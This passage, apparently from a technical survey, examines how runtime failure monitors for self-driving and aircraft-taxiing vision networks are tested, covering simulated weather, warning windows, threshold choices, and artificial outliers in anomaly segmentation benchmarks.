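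The networks under test turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. An image has no single correct angle, because that depends on the car's speed and how it will steer afterwards. Stocco and colleagues therefore defined failure as the car hitting something or leaving the road.

The weather generator has a day/night cycle, rain, snow and fog. Rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. Each effect rises and falls smoothly over 60 seconds, so the car drives every part of the track in both mild and severe conditions. Three networks each drove two laps on three tracks under each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs. The conditions were sunshine, each effect alone, and the day/night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. After each failure the simulator put the car back on the road, so one run could contain many failures.

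SelfOracle's novelty score is the mean squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on sunny images of the same tracks. The monitor averages this error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not cause an alarm.

To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on sunny images. They then chose the value that a share ε of sunny images should exceed:

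θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted curve. In the paper's example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%. This method needs no examples of failures or bad weather, so the test conditions do not affect the threshold.

The simulator recorded 10 to 12 frames a second. Stocco and colleagues labeled the frames around each failure based on when the car failed, as follows:

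| Frames | Label | How an alarm counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 51 before the failure | Anomalous window | Correct |
| 50 to 1 before the failure | Reaction period | Ignored |
| 1 to 60 after the failure | Healing period | Ignored |
| All others, in blocks of 30 | Normal windows | False |

Stocco and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it came roughly eight to four seconds before the failure. Later alarms did not count, because a fallback would need the last four seconds or so, called the reaction period, to act. They scored the monitor afterwards on recorded frames, so its alarms never slowed the car.

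The best version used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed code. Its results for all three networks together were:

| Measure | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False alarm rate, injected weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False alarm rate, sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 28% | 32% |

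The introduction of the SelfOracle paper reports that SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures and gives a false alarm rate of 1% in sunshine, but the results table gives 4.6% at that threshold. DeepRoad, an earlier method, predicted 33% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 9.7% in injected weather.

The rate of 11.9% also understates how long the alarm was on. Stocco and colleagues assumed that the first alarm would start the fallback, so they left out false alarms that directly followed another. In the published counts, an autoencoder that never raised an alarm was scored on 16,242 normal windows, while the variational autoencoder was scored on 8,649 windows of the same recordings. If the 7,593 missing windows are all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the variational autoencoder was in alarm in 53% of the normal windows. Random alarms in 53% of all windows would have predicted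 about 53% of the failures. SelfOracle predicted 77%, which is better, but much of its success comes from being in alarm for about half of the drive.

### The same recordings with different scoring

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared monitors that use the network's own uncertainty (Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles) with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on maps of which image regions influence the steering. The 265 failures came from existing Udacity recordings of driving in extreme weather, in moderate weather, and in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks steering. They tested whether each monitor gave a warning one, two or three seconds before the car left the road.

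On average, an ensemble of 50 networks caught 94% of the failures, and 96% of its alarms were correct. An ensemble of five also caught 94%, but only 78% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle caught 79%, and 60% of its alarms were correct. It did worst with the faulty networks, where it caught 82% of the failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. A faulty network in sunshine receives ordinary images until the car starts to leave its lane, so a monitor that checks only the images can detect little before then.

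In extreme weather, only the ensemble of 50 networks outperformed SelfOracle, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles do so under all conditions. On a combined score that gives more weight to caught failures than to false alarms, SelfOracle scored 92 out of 100 in extreme weather, while the ensembles of five and ten networks scored 87. Grewal and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of newly trained networks on replayed recordings, so these networks had apparently not been steering the car when it failed.

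*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte et al., 2023) had already tested some of the same methods and found almost the opposite. Its monitor, MarMot, alters each image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering. For example, if it mirrors the image, the network should steer by the same angle in the opposite direction. The score is the difference between the expected and actual angles. In the Udacity simulator, the mirror check caught 54% of the failures in bad weather. A contrast check caught 88% of the failures of faulty networks.

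Both teams used the same 30 recordings of rain, fog and snow, and Ayerdi and colleagues added one with a day/night cycle. The table shows the shares of failures the monitors caught.

| Monitor | Warning required 1–3 seconds ahead (2024) | Any alarm since the car was last put back on the road (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 84% | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 92% | 26% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83% | 17% |

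Besides the warning window, the tests differed in how they set thresholds. Ayerdi and colleagues set each threshold 10% above the highest score in normal driving, so a single odd frame in sunshine could raise the threshold for the whole test. Grewal and colleagues fitted a curve to the normal scores and reported each method at the confidence level at which it performed best. Thresholds alone do not explain the reversal, because in the 2023 test the AUROC, which needs no threshold, was 0.90 for SelfOracle, 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.52 for Monte Carlo dropout.

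The 2023 test's method of counting alarms probably helped SelfOracle. The weather was already active when the recordings began, and a single alarm at any time before a failure counted as a detection. False alarms were counted only on sunny laps. A monitor that raised an alarm constantly in fog would therefore catch every failure in fog, and none of its alarms while the car was driving well there would count as false.

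### Monitors whose alarms affect the car

In more recent work, the monitor's alarm triggers braking. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains a monitor to estimate the collision risk of a planned path. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator for collision scenarios, the car braked to a standstill when the estimated risk was high. This lowered the collision rate of UniAD, a network that plans a path from camera images, from 63.9% to 23.7%. The result measures the benefit of the alarm directly, without a warning window. But a car that always braked would have even fewer collisions, so such a test also has to count needless stops.

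A failure predictor can also guide the search for failures. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used one in the CARLA simulator to pick out near misses, then made small changes to those scenes. They found 38% more failures than with an existing failure predictor and 129% more than with a random approach.

A monitor can score high by detecting the situation rather than the failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors of a planning network called VAD. A novelty score computed from front-camera features had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level. Other monitors scored high at predicting large heading errors, but these errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads, and the driving command alone, such as "turn left", predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Simulated weather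 can mislead a tester in the same way, as can pooling clean and corrupted images.

### Which crashes are perception errors

SelfOracle's labels suit networks that map images directly to steering. When perception is a separate component, a crash does not prove that perception was wrong. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this on the driving network DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP. In 95.9% of the collisions, the network had detected the other road user and still hit it. The study counted a road user as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, and stricter or looser limits changed the result only moderately. If a tester labelled every collision as a perception error, a perception monitor that correctly accepted these detections would appear to miss almost all of the errors.

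In a simulator, unlike on a road, a tester can check whether a perception error caused a failure by repeating the run with the perception output replaced by the true positions of all objects. If the car now avoids the failure, the perception error was probably necessary for it. *MoDitector* (2025) did this in CARLA for failures it had attributed to perception, starting from the first perception error in each. Perfect perception prevented 89.2% of these failures. In the rest, either something else contributed or the correction came too late.

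For taxiing aircraft, the simulator supplies the true position at every moment. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) counts a failure when the aircraft is too far from the runway's centreline or at too large an angle to it. Its monitor uses the network's recent outputs to forecast this distance and angle. Failures labelled this way include small excursions as well as crashes, but the number of failures depends on the chosen limits.

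### Searching CARLA for weather that causes failures

In CARLA, the tester sets numbers for cloud, rain, fog and the height of the sun, and the simulator renders the scene to match. A low sun lengthens the shadows, and rain adds falling streaks and reflecting puddles. Fog thickens with distance, unlike the fog in the standard corruption suite. But these settings change only what the cameras record. Rain does not make the road slippery, and fog does not shorten the range of the simulated lidar unless the tester changes a separate setting.

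Sensor faults, such as an object covering part of the lens, change the camera's image but not the scene. A simple mask over the image can hide a lane line, but it does not reproduce how wet dirt on the lens scatters light from oncoming headlights.

With so many settings, testers need a way to find the combinations that cause failures. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, built a tool for this. The user specifies a range for each setting, such as 0 to 100 for cloud and rain, and the tool runs scenes of 30 to 60 seconds. It gives each scene a score

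TS = Σ w_k · I_k

where I_k counts infractions of one type, such as collisions or red lights, and w_k is the weight of that type. One of its search methods starts with random settings. If a scene scores high, the next settings come from its neighbourhood, and otherwise they come from anywhere in the range.

The tool supports sensor faults, but the published searches varied cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested a driving network that had scored 100% on CARLA's original benchmark, with 100 scenes per town and search method:

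| Town | Failed scenes, random settings | Failed scenes, neighbourhood search | Time, random | Time, neighbourhood search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3 | 17% | 27% | 325 minutes | 384 minutes |
| Town 5 | 13% | 21% | 140 minutes | 176 minutes |

The failures found by the search clustered in heavy rain and at dusk. In Town 3 they occurred around a tunnel and near traffic lights and stop signs.

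These failures are useful for testing whether a monitor warns, but the search determines how frequent they are, so 27% is not an estimate of how often the network fails in rain. Safety gain and residual hazard are shares of all inputs, so they would change with the search method even if the monitor stayed the same. Several failures at one tunnel are also not independent of each other.

ANTI-CARLA's failure labels are also a problem for testing monitors, because they cover unfinished routes as well as collisions and traffic violations. When Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a second driving network on the same 100 random scenes in Town 5, it failed in 23, compared with 13 for the first. Most of the difference came from runs that exceeded the time limit, and the second network had fewer collisions and other infractions. A test that used these labels would count it as a miss if a perception monitor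 raised no alarm for a car that had merely stopped.

The weather also stays constant within each scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues note as a limitation that the tool doesn't generate a sequence of conditions leading up to a failure. A tester can use the tool to find weather in which the network fails, but must then add the onset of that weather to the scene before measuring how early a monitor warns.

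### Taxiing in X-Plane

Many aircraft studies use X-Plane, a flight simulator also used for pilot training, and a network called TaxiNet. TaxiNet uses an onboard camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

X-Plane lets the tester change the time of day, the clouds and the runway separately. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used this to look for TaxiNet's failures. The network performed poorly in the early morning and could not cope with runway intersections. At 8 am it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true, so cloud has no single severity scale for this network. The researchers suspected that strong shadows caused the poor performance on clear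 afternoons. To test this, they varied only the time of day under a clear sky. They also compared images from a fixed position with the shadows switched on and off, which can't be done on a real runway.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal trained and tested a monitor for TaxiNet in X-Plane, using a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres a second (*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, 2023). Their twelve training conditions combined two times of day (9 am and 9 pm), two cloud conditions (clear and overcast) and three runways.

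For each condition, Gupta and colleagues placed the aircraft at about a million combinations of sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. At each one, X-Plane rendered the camera image, TaxiNet produced its estimates, and the controller used them to compute a steering command. The researchers then calculated which of these starting states would lead the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. They drew 20,000 random states per condition and labelled each state's image unsafe if that state led off the runway. The monitor is an image classifier trained on these 240,000 labelled images, so unlike SelfOracle it learns from failures.

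The test covered the three training runways at a new time of day, 5 pm, and runways at two new airports. The monitor caught between 90.3% and 97.4% of the unsafe images, and its overall accuracy was between 89.7% and 98.2%. It did worst at San Francisco, one of the new airports. In one of the two cloud conditions there, it caught 90.3% of the unsafe images and its overall accuracy was 89.7%. Its accuracy on safe images must therefore have been below 89.7%, so it raised a false alarm on more than 10% of them.

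The design is strong because the labels describe what would happen to the aircraft and the test includes an hour and two airports that the monitor was not trained on. However, the cloud conditions were the same as in training. Gupta and colleagues also note that most states near the edge of the runway are unsafe in the training data, so the monitor could learn to raise an alarm whenever the edge is close. The figures therefore partly measure how well it recognises an aircraft that is already off course. The test images show random states rather than successive frames, so the catch rates do not measure how early the monitor would warn during a real taxi run. The evaluation took place entirely in simulation.

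In another X-Plane experiment, *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) used a TaxiNet trained on images from 8 am to noon and tested its monitor between 5 pm and 10 pm. The monitor raised an alarm after 13 to 17 time steps on average, and never did so when there was no shift. But the aircraft consistently failed only after about 6:20 pm, so an alarm at 5:30 pm would correctly detect the shift to evening light but may be a false alarm for a monitor meant to detect errors.

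### Choices that change the result

SelfOracle's performance hardly fell when Stocco and colleagues required warnings up to six seconds before a failure. They advise caution because they designed the weather to intensify smoothly, so the images show signs of trouble long before the car fails. A monitor has much less time when bad weather starts suddenly. In Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated rain began 20 seconds into each taxi run, TaxiNet-style estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

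Ayerdi and colleagues also tested a small physical rover, whose camera images they corrupted digitally after 20 seconds of normal driving. The rover left its track five to seven seconds later on average. Every monitor's results fell sharply when it had to raise an alarm one or two seconds before the rover left the track. Results did not drop comparably at short warning times in their simulator recordings, where the weather was active from the start.

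The tester can see the effect of onset by plotting the monitor's score against time and marking when the weather starts and when the car fails. If the alarm starts with the weather and stays on whether or not the car fails, a long lead time shows only that the weather began long before the failure. If the onset is sudden, no correct alarm can come before it, so the results must drop sharply once the required warning time exceeds the time from onset to failure.

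**Warning window.** Studies often define the window in frames, but its length in seconds depends on the frame rate. Fifteen frames last 1.5 seconds at 10 frames a second and half a second at 30. Grewal and colleagues found that their recordings came from different machines with different frame rates, so they replaced a fixed window of 15 frames with one based on the actual rate. This changed the results of SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Testers can reveal such an effect by reporting the share of failures caught at several warning times, measured in seconds. Rules that exclude repeated alarms also make the number of normal windows differ between monitors scored on the same recordings, as in the SelfOracle results.

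The choice of normal windows matters just as much. On one of the rover's circuits, MarMot's mirror check raised no false alarms on 30 ordinary laps. When Ayerdi and colleagues added corruptions mild enough for the rover to complete its laps, the check raised an alarm on half of those laps. Measuring the false alarm rate only on ordinary laps would have missed this, so the test also needs runs in which the vehicle copes with bad weather.

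*Runtime Input Monitoring of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Ballout, Berta and colleagues, 2025) compared three monitors of a self-parking car in the CARLA simulator under two kinds of image noise. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, did best when the tuning data contained no noise. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely neighbouring examples lie, did better when the tuning data included noisy images, which requires developers to anticipate the noise.

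Choosing the best threshold after the test has a similar effect, and Grewal and colleagues did this for every method they compared. A tester can detect such tuning by holding back one kind of weather, for instance by tuning on rain and snow and testing on fog. If the results are much worse on fog, they depended on knowing the conditions in advance.

Two runs with the same settings can end differently, because traffic moves randomly and small timing differences grow in a closed loop. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore trained each version of its driving network three times and evaluated every trained network nine times in CARLA. SelfOracle's test used one run per combination of network, track and condition. If a scene leads to a crash in three of nine repeats, a single run has a two-in-three chance of ending safely, and any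 alarm in that run would then count as false. Repeating some runs with identical settings reveals the problem, because failures occur at a different time or not at all.

Testers can reduce this randomness by making the simulator wait for the network before it computes the next frame, as Ramakrishna and colleagues did. But this also hides the monitor's computing time. On the rover's computer, Monte Carlo dropout took 0.175 seconds per image, while the camera delivered a new image every 0.1 seconds. In a simulator that waits, such a monitor would seem to keep up with the camera, so the tester has to measure the computing time on the vehicle's hardware and subtract it from the lead time.

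## Testing monitors on pasted and generated outliers

Corruptions and simulated weather change how familiar objects look. To test a monitor on semantic shift, such as a mattress in the lane, testers add unfamiliar objects to the data.

Most of these tests involve semantic segmentation, in which the perception network assigns every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual training set is Cityscapes, which has 19 classes such as road, car and person. A mattress belongs to none of them, so almost any label the network gives it is wrong. In this task, called anomaly segmentation, the monitor computes a novelty score for every pixel, and the test measures whether the highest scores fall on the strange object.

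Some wrong labels matter more than others, but the benchmarks count them equally. A car will still brake if it mistakes a tiger for a person, but not if it mistakes the tiger for road.

### Five ways to make an outlier

The simplest way to create a test outlier is to paste a cut-out object into a photograph. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) does this in a test set called Fishyscapes Static. The researchers took objects of 12 classes that do not occur in Cityscapes, such as cows, sofas and boats, from the photo collection Pascal VOC. They overlaid these on Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds in the upper half. They matched the objects to the look of the Cityscapes images, but without 3D models they could not correct the shadows and lighting. The outline of each cut-out also serves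 as the pixel label. The set has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images.

Rendering avoids the lighting problem because the simulator draws the object and the street together. StreetHazards places models from an external library in street scenes from the CARLA simulator. *SDAC*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, uses the same simulator and adds lidar data. In 375 of its images, one to three obstacles such as boxes or traffic cones lie on the road ahead, and another 377 show a truck or a bus, neither of which appears in the training images. SDAC also includes 1,861 ordinary training scenes, because a monitor that hasn't learned what normal scenes look like in this simulator might treat every rendered image as strange.

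SDAC also contains accident scenes in which a person lies on the road. In these scenes, the overlap between one segmentation network's "person" pixels and the true ones was 3%, compared with 82% in normal scenes. It was still 68% in rain and fog without an accident, so the person's posture probably caused most of the drop. Tests that add only unknown classes do not cover such failures on known classes.

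A diffusion model can also draw the object directly into a photograph, following a text description. This is called inpainting.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates feature vectors rather than images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each known class, with one covariance for all classes, and samples vectors from regions where the density is very low. Developers use these vectors to train a monitor, but the vectors are a poor test for a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance. A low density under this Gaussian means a large Mahalanobis distance, so such a monitor would flag the sampled vectors by definition. It would still miss a real object of an unknown class whose features resemble those of a known class.

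Developers of self-driving cars now also generate whole scenes with driving world models, networks trained to produce realistic sensor recordings of traffic. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for several cameras at once, and the user can set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's world model, presented in February 2026, generates both camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. These models can show how an unusual event develops over time, but testers have to add any pixel labels afterwards.

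| Method | What the tester gets | Where the labels come from | What can give the outlier away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Photograph with a cut-out object | Outline of the cut-out | Edges, lighting, odd position |
| Rendering | Simulated image, sometimes lidar | Simulator | Object model more or less detailed than its surroundings |
| Inpainting | Photograph with a generated object | A second network | Generated texture within a camera image |
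| Feature sampling | Feature vector | Known in advance | Low density by construction |
| World model | Generated recording of a whole scene | Added afterwards | Generated texture everywhere |

### From a text prompt to pixel labels

De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, published a complete inpainting pipeline called POC. It combines the image generator Stable Diffusion with a segmentation model that finds whatever a text describes. To add a garbage bag to a street scene, it works as follows:

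1. The user names the object ("garbage bag") and a place for it ("the road").
2. The segmentation model finds the road, and the pipeline picks a region of random size and position on it.
3. The pipeline cuts out a square around this region, and Stable Diffusion fills the region in response to the prompt "A good photo of garbage bag".
4. The segmentation model searches the changed area for a garbage bag. Its outline becomes the pixel label. If the model finds no bag, the pipeline discards the image.
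5. The pipeline blends the new object into the original photograph, because Stable Diffusion also makes small changes around it, for instance to lane markings.

The last step computes each pixel as

x_new = (1 − m)·x + m·x_gen

where x is the original pixel, x_gen the generated one and m the object's mask after smoothing. Inside the object m is 1, far from it m is 0, and at the outline the two pictures mix. The smoothing keeps some of the generated shadows and reflections near the object.

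De Jorge and colleagues checked two of these choices with human judges. They preferred a guided location in 43% of comparisons and a random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. The team also tested running the finished image through a generative model again to smooth the transitions. The judges preferred the result in only 4% of cases, and in 25% it added artefacts that made the image clearly less realistic, so the pipeline omits this step.

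The automatic rejection in step 4 removes failed generations, but it can also bias the test. An object is kept only if the segmentation model recognises it, so the test may exclude dark, partly hidden or oddly shaped objects that would also be hard for a monitor. A tester can estimate this bias by having people check a sample of the discarded images.

### Keeping training and test outliers apart

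Many developers also train their monitors on artificial outliers. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes the common method, outlier exposure. Developers paste objects from a photo collection such as COCO into Cityscapes images and train the network to treat the pasted pixels as anomalous.

If the same generator makes both the training and the test outliers, a monitor can score well by learning to recognize that generator's output. A monitor that flagged every pasted pixel and nothing else would get a perfect score on pasted objects but miss every real outlier, such as a mattress. *ClimaOoD* (2025), a synthetic set with 93 kinds of strange object and six weather conditions, serves as both a benchmark and training data, so developers who train on it need a different test set.

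De Jorge and colleagues' results show how much the choice of training outliers matters. They trained RPL, which adds an anomaly detector to a frozen segmentation network, on different outliers and tested it on their own inpainted objects and on photographs of real ones. The real photographs came from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, for which researchers placed objects such as boxes and toys on streets, and from the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which uses photographs from the web.

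The table shows average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a strange object, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds for flagging a pixel. A perfect monitor scores 100.

| Outliers used in training | Inpainted objects in Cityscapes images | Real objects, Lost and Found | Real objects, SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 1.6 | 53.0 |
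| Pasted COCO objects | 88.4 | 58.4 | 78.3 |
| Inpainted, COCO classes | 94.3 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Inpainted, same 25 classes as the inpainted test | 93.2 | 74.2 | 78.2 |

Replacing pasted COCO objects with inpainted ones improved RPL's score on inpainted test objects. It also helped on Lost and Found, so some of what RPL learned carries over to real objects. But on SegmentMeIfYouCan the score fell by ten points, and the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels rose from 18% to 47%. A team that tested only on inpainted objects would have missed this loss. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan differ too much from Cityscapes for the more realistic objects to help.

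Training on the 25 object classes used in the inpainted test gave no advantage on that test. The researchers think the greater variety of the 80 COCO classes made up for their difference from the test classes. Whatever the reason, keeping the training and test object classes separate is not enough when both sets use the same generator.

Artificial outliers can also influence a monitor outside training. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021), which introduced PEBAL, used the public Fishyscapes validation images to choose which version of the trained network to submit. Some of those images contain pasted objects of the same kind as those in the hidden test. Yan and Elger's method needs no training on outliers, but it uses four internal outputs of the segmentation network that earlier researchers selected because those outputs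 responded to anomalies.

The same problem occurs outside driving. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that validation scores with synthetic anomalies were usually perfect, while scores on unknown anomalies could be low, so the researchers did not use the validation score to decide when to stop training.

### Scores on artificial and real objects

The first Fishyscapes results showed a large gap. Besides the Static set and Lost and Found, Blum and colleagues made Fishyscapes Web by regularly collecting new objects from the internet and pasting them into Cityscapes images. The table gives the average precision of five methods. The feature density method is their own. The void classifier learns from Cityscapes pixels that belong to no class, and the Dirichlet method trains the network to give such pixels an uncertain output.

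| Method | Web, March 2019 (pasted) | Web, June 2019 (pasted) | Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 78.9 | 41.9 | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 10.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 52.1 | 54.7 | 48.7 | 9.8 |
| Dirichlet | 27.7 | 43.6 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Output entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

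The best method on Static ranked fourth of these five on real objects, and the Dirichlet method moved from fourth to first. But with thresholds set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, the Dirichlet method flagged 47% of the ordinary pixels in Lost and Found, while the void classifier flagged 22%. The best monitor on real objects therefore also depends on the measure.

The ranking still changed with newer methods. De Jorge and colleagues compared RPL with Mask2Anomaly and RbA, which score whole image regions instead of single pixels. All three were trained on pasted COCO objects. The table shows their F1 scores at the best threshold for each test set.

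| Method | Fishyscapes Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) | SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies (real) | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 83.8 | 58.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 82.7 | 70.9 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| RbA | 67.0 | 69.7 | 84.7 | 94.9 |

RPL ranked first on pasted objects and last on all three real sets. But on Lost and Found, it had the lowest false positive rate at 95% detection, 3.2% compared with 8.7% for RbA and 13.1% for Mask2Anomaly.

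Results from two papers allow a rough comparison between rendered and real objects. Gong and colleagues used rendered objects to test PEBAL, which trains on COCO outliers, and SML, which only rescales the network's own class scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both methods on real objects, including RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs from the internet. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels that each method flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better.

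| Test set | SML | PEBAL |
|---|---|---|
| SDAC trucks and buses (rendered) | 76% | 18% |
| SDAC obstacles (rendered) | 73% | 23% |
| RoadAnomaly (real) | 71% | 45% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies (real) | 40% | 41% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles (real) | 37% | 13% |

PEBAL's large lead on rendered objects shrinks on RoadAnomaly and disappears on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies. The underlying networks were trained on different images, so the objects alone don't explain the difference. PEBAL's AUROC on the rendered obstacles was 0.954, but at the threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels, it would flag almost a quarter of ordinary pixels as anomalous.

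The gap has since narrowed for the best methods on Fishyscapes. *OoDDINO* (2025) reached an average precision of 95.3 on Static and 93.1 on Lost and Found. Other real photographs remain harder. VL-Anomaly, a method by He and colleagues, scored 95.1 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies but only 79.2 on RoadAnomaly. It scored higher than Mask2Anomaly on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies (95.1 to 88.7) but lower on the obstacles (91.0 to 93.3). Rankings therefore also change between real datasets, so a change in ranking between pasted and real objects does not by itself prove that pasting caused it.

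### Size, distance and background

Part of the gap between scores comes from the number of anomalous pixels. Random scores have an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 2.5% in Fishyscapes Static and 0.3% in Lost and Found. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), it is about 14% in that benchmark's anomaly track. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the anomalous pixels and flags 1% of the ordinary ones in every set. If π is the share of anomalous pixels, then

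precision = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.01(1 − π))

This gives 19% on Lost and Found, 67% on Static and 93% on the anomaly track, even though the monitor's false positive and false negative rates are the same on all three. False positive rates at a fixed detection rate do not have this problem, so they are safer for comparing test sets.

Objects in the anomaly track range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so any pixel-based measure gives the largest object about 7,240 times the weight of the smallest. A monitor could miss many small obstacles and still score well. Counting detected objects instead of pixels corrects this, and OoDDINO includes such measures for SegmentMeIfYouCan.

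The same simulator rendered everything in SDAC, so it shows the effect of object type and size without any change in realism. On SDAC, OpenDet, an object detector that can report unknown objects, had an average precision of 55.5 for trucks and buses but 5.3 for the small obstacles.

An object takes up less of the image the farther it is from the camera. SDAC's cameras cover 110 degrees with 2,048 pixels, which gives a focal length of about 717 pixels. A box half a metre wide is 717 × 0.5/10 ≈ 36 pixels wide at 10 metres, but only 7 pixels wide at 50 metres. Its area shrinks from about 1,300 pixels to about 50. Blum and colleagues chose the sizes in Fishyscapes Static at random, so a pasted sofa has no definite distance from the car, and we cannot tell from the test whether the monitor would detect it early enough for the car to brake.

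The background can lower a monitor's average precision even when the objects stay the same. De Jorge and colleagues inpainted the same 25 classes into Cityscapes images, images of Indian roads, and images taken in bad weather and at night. The average precision of Mask2Anomaly, trained on pasted COCO objects, fell from 93.9 on Cityscapes to 85.5 on the Indian roads and 72.8 in bad weather and at night. The strange objects kept very high anomaly scores throughout, but ordinary pixels, such as those of a night sky, now scored high as well. They argue that a test of strange objects should use the same kind of scenes as the training set. This isolates the effect of the object, but a lane keeper also has to notice strange objects in other conditions, such as a mattress at night.

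A test that uses real objects can still be unrepresentative. The Fishyscapes photographs all show daytime scenes in clear weather (*Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2023), and methods that do well on existing benchmarks often do worse in low light and dense fog (*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, 2025).

### Blending edges and the familiar-object control

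A monitor may respond only to artefacts of how a cow was added to an image and still be scored as having detected the cow. A pasted cow may have too sharp an outline or be lit from the wrong side, and its pixels carry the noise and compression of another camera. An inpainted cow has the texture of the image generator's output. In some of the foggy images in Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues applied the fog only to the ordinary pixels, so the added object looks clear in a hazy street.

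The results for Fishyscapes Web suggest that some methods were detecting blending artefacts. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the blending, for example by adding motion blur and blur that depends on position in the image. The feature density method's score fell from 78.9 to 41.9. The objects also changed, but harder objects are unlikely to explain the drop, because the void classifier, Monte Carlo dropout and the Dirichlet method all improved. The benchmark's organisers later concluded that methods based on feature vectors had been detecting blending artefacts in the March images.

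Like artefacts, an object's position can be a false clue. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* points out that random pasting in another test set, WD-Pascal, disturbs the layout of the scene. A monitor may react to a sheep floating above the street because of its position, and then miss one standing on the road.

A tester can expose these shortcuts by pasting familiar objects into the images in the same way and counting the alarms. A familiar car should not raise an alarm just because it was pasted in. The Fishyscapes organisers added such a control in January 2020, using cars, people and other objects from the Cityscapes training images. It did not affect the scores of the feature-based methods, which suggests that the better blending had already removed the artefacts those methods relied on. However, the familiar objects were not given the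 random placement and colour adjustment that the strange ones received, so the control could not reveal a monitor that reacted to either step.

De Jorge and colleagues also added familiar objects such as cars and people to their inpainted test sets, so that monitors could not score well just by recognising generated pixels. Their main results combine familiar and unfamiliar objects into a single score per test set, but separate alarm rates for each would be more useful.

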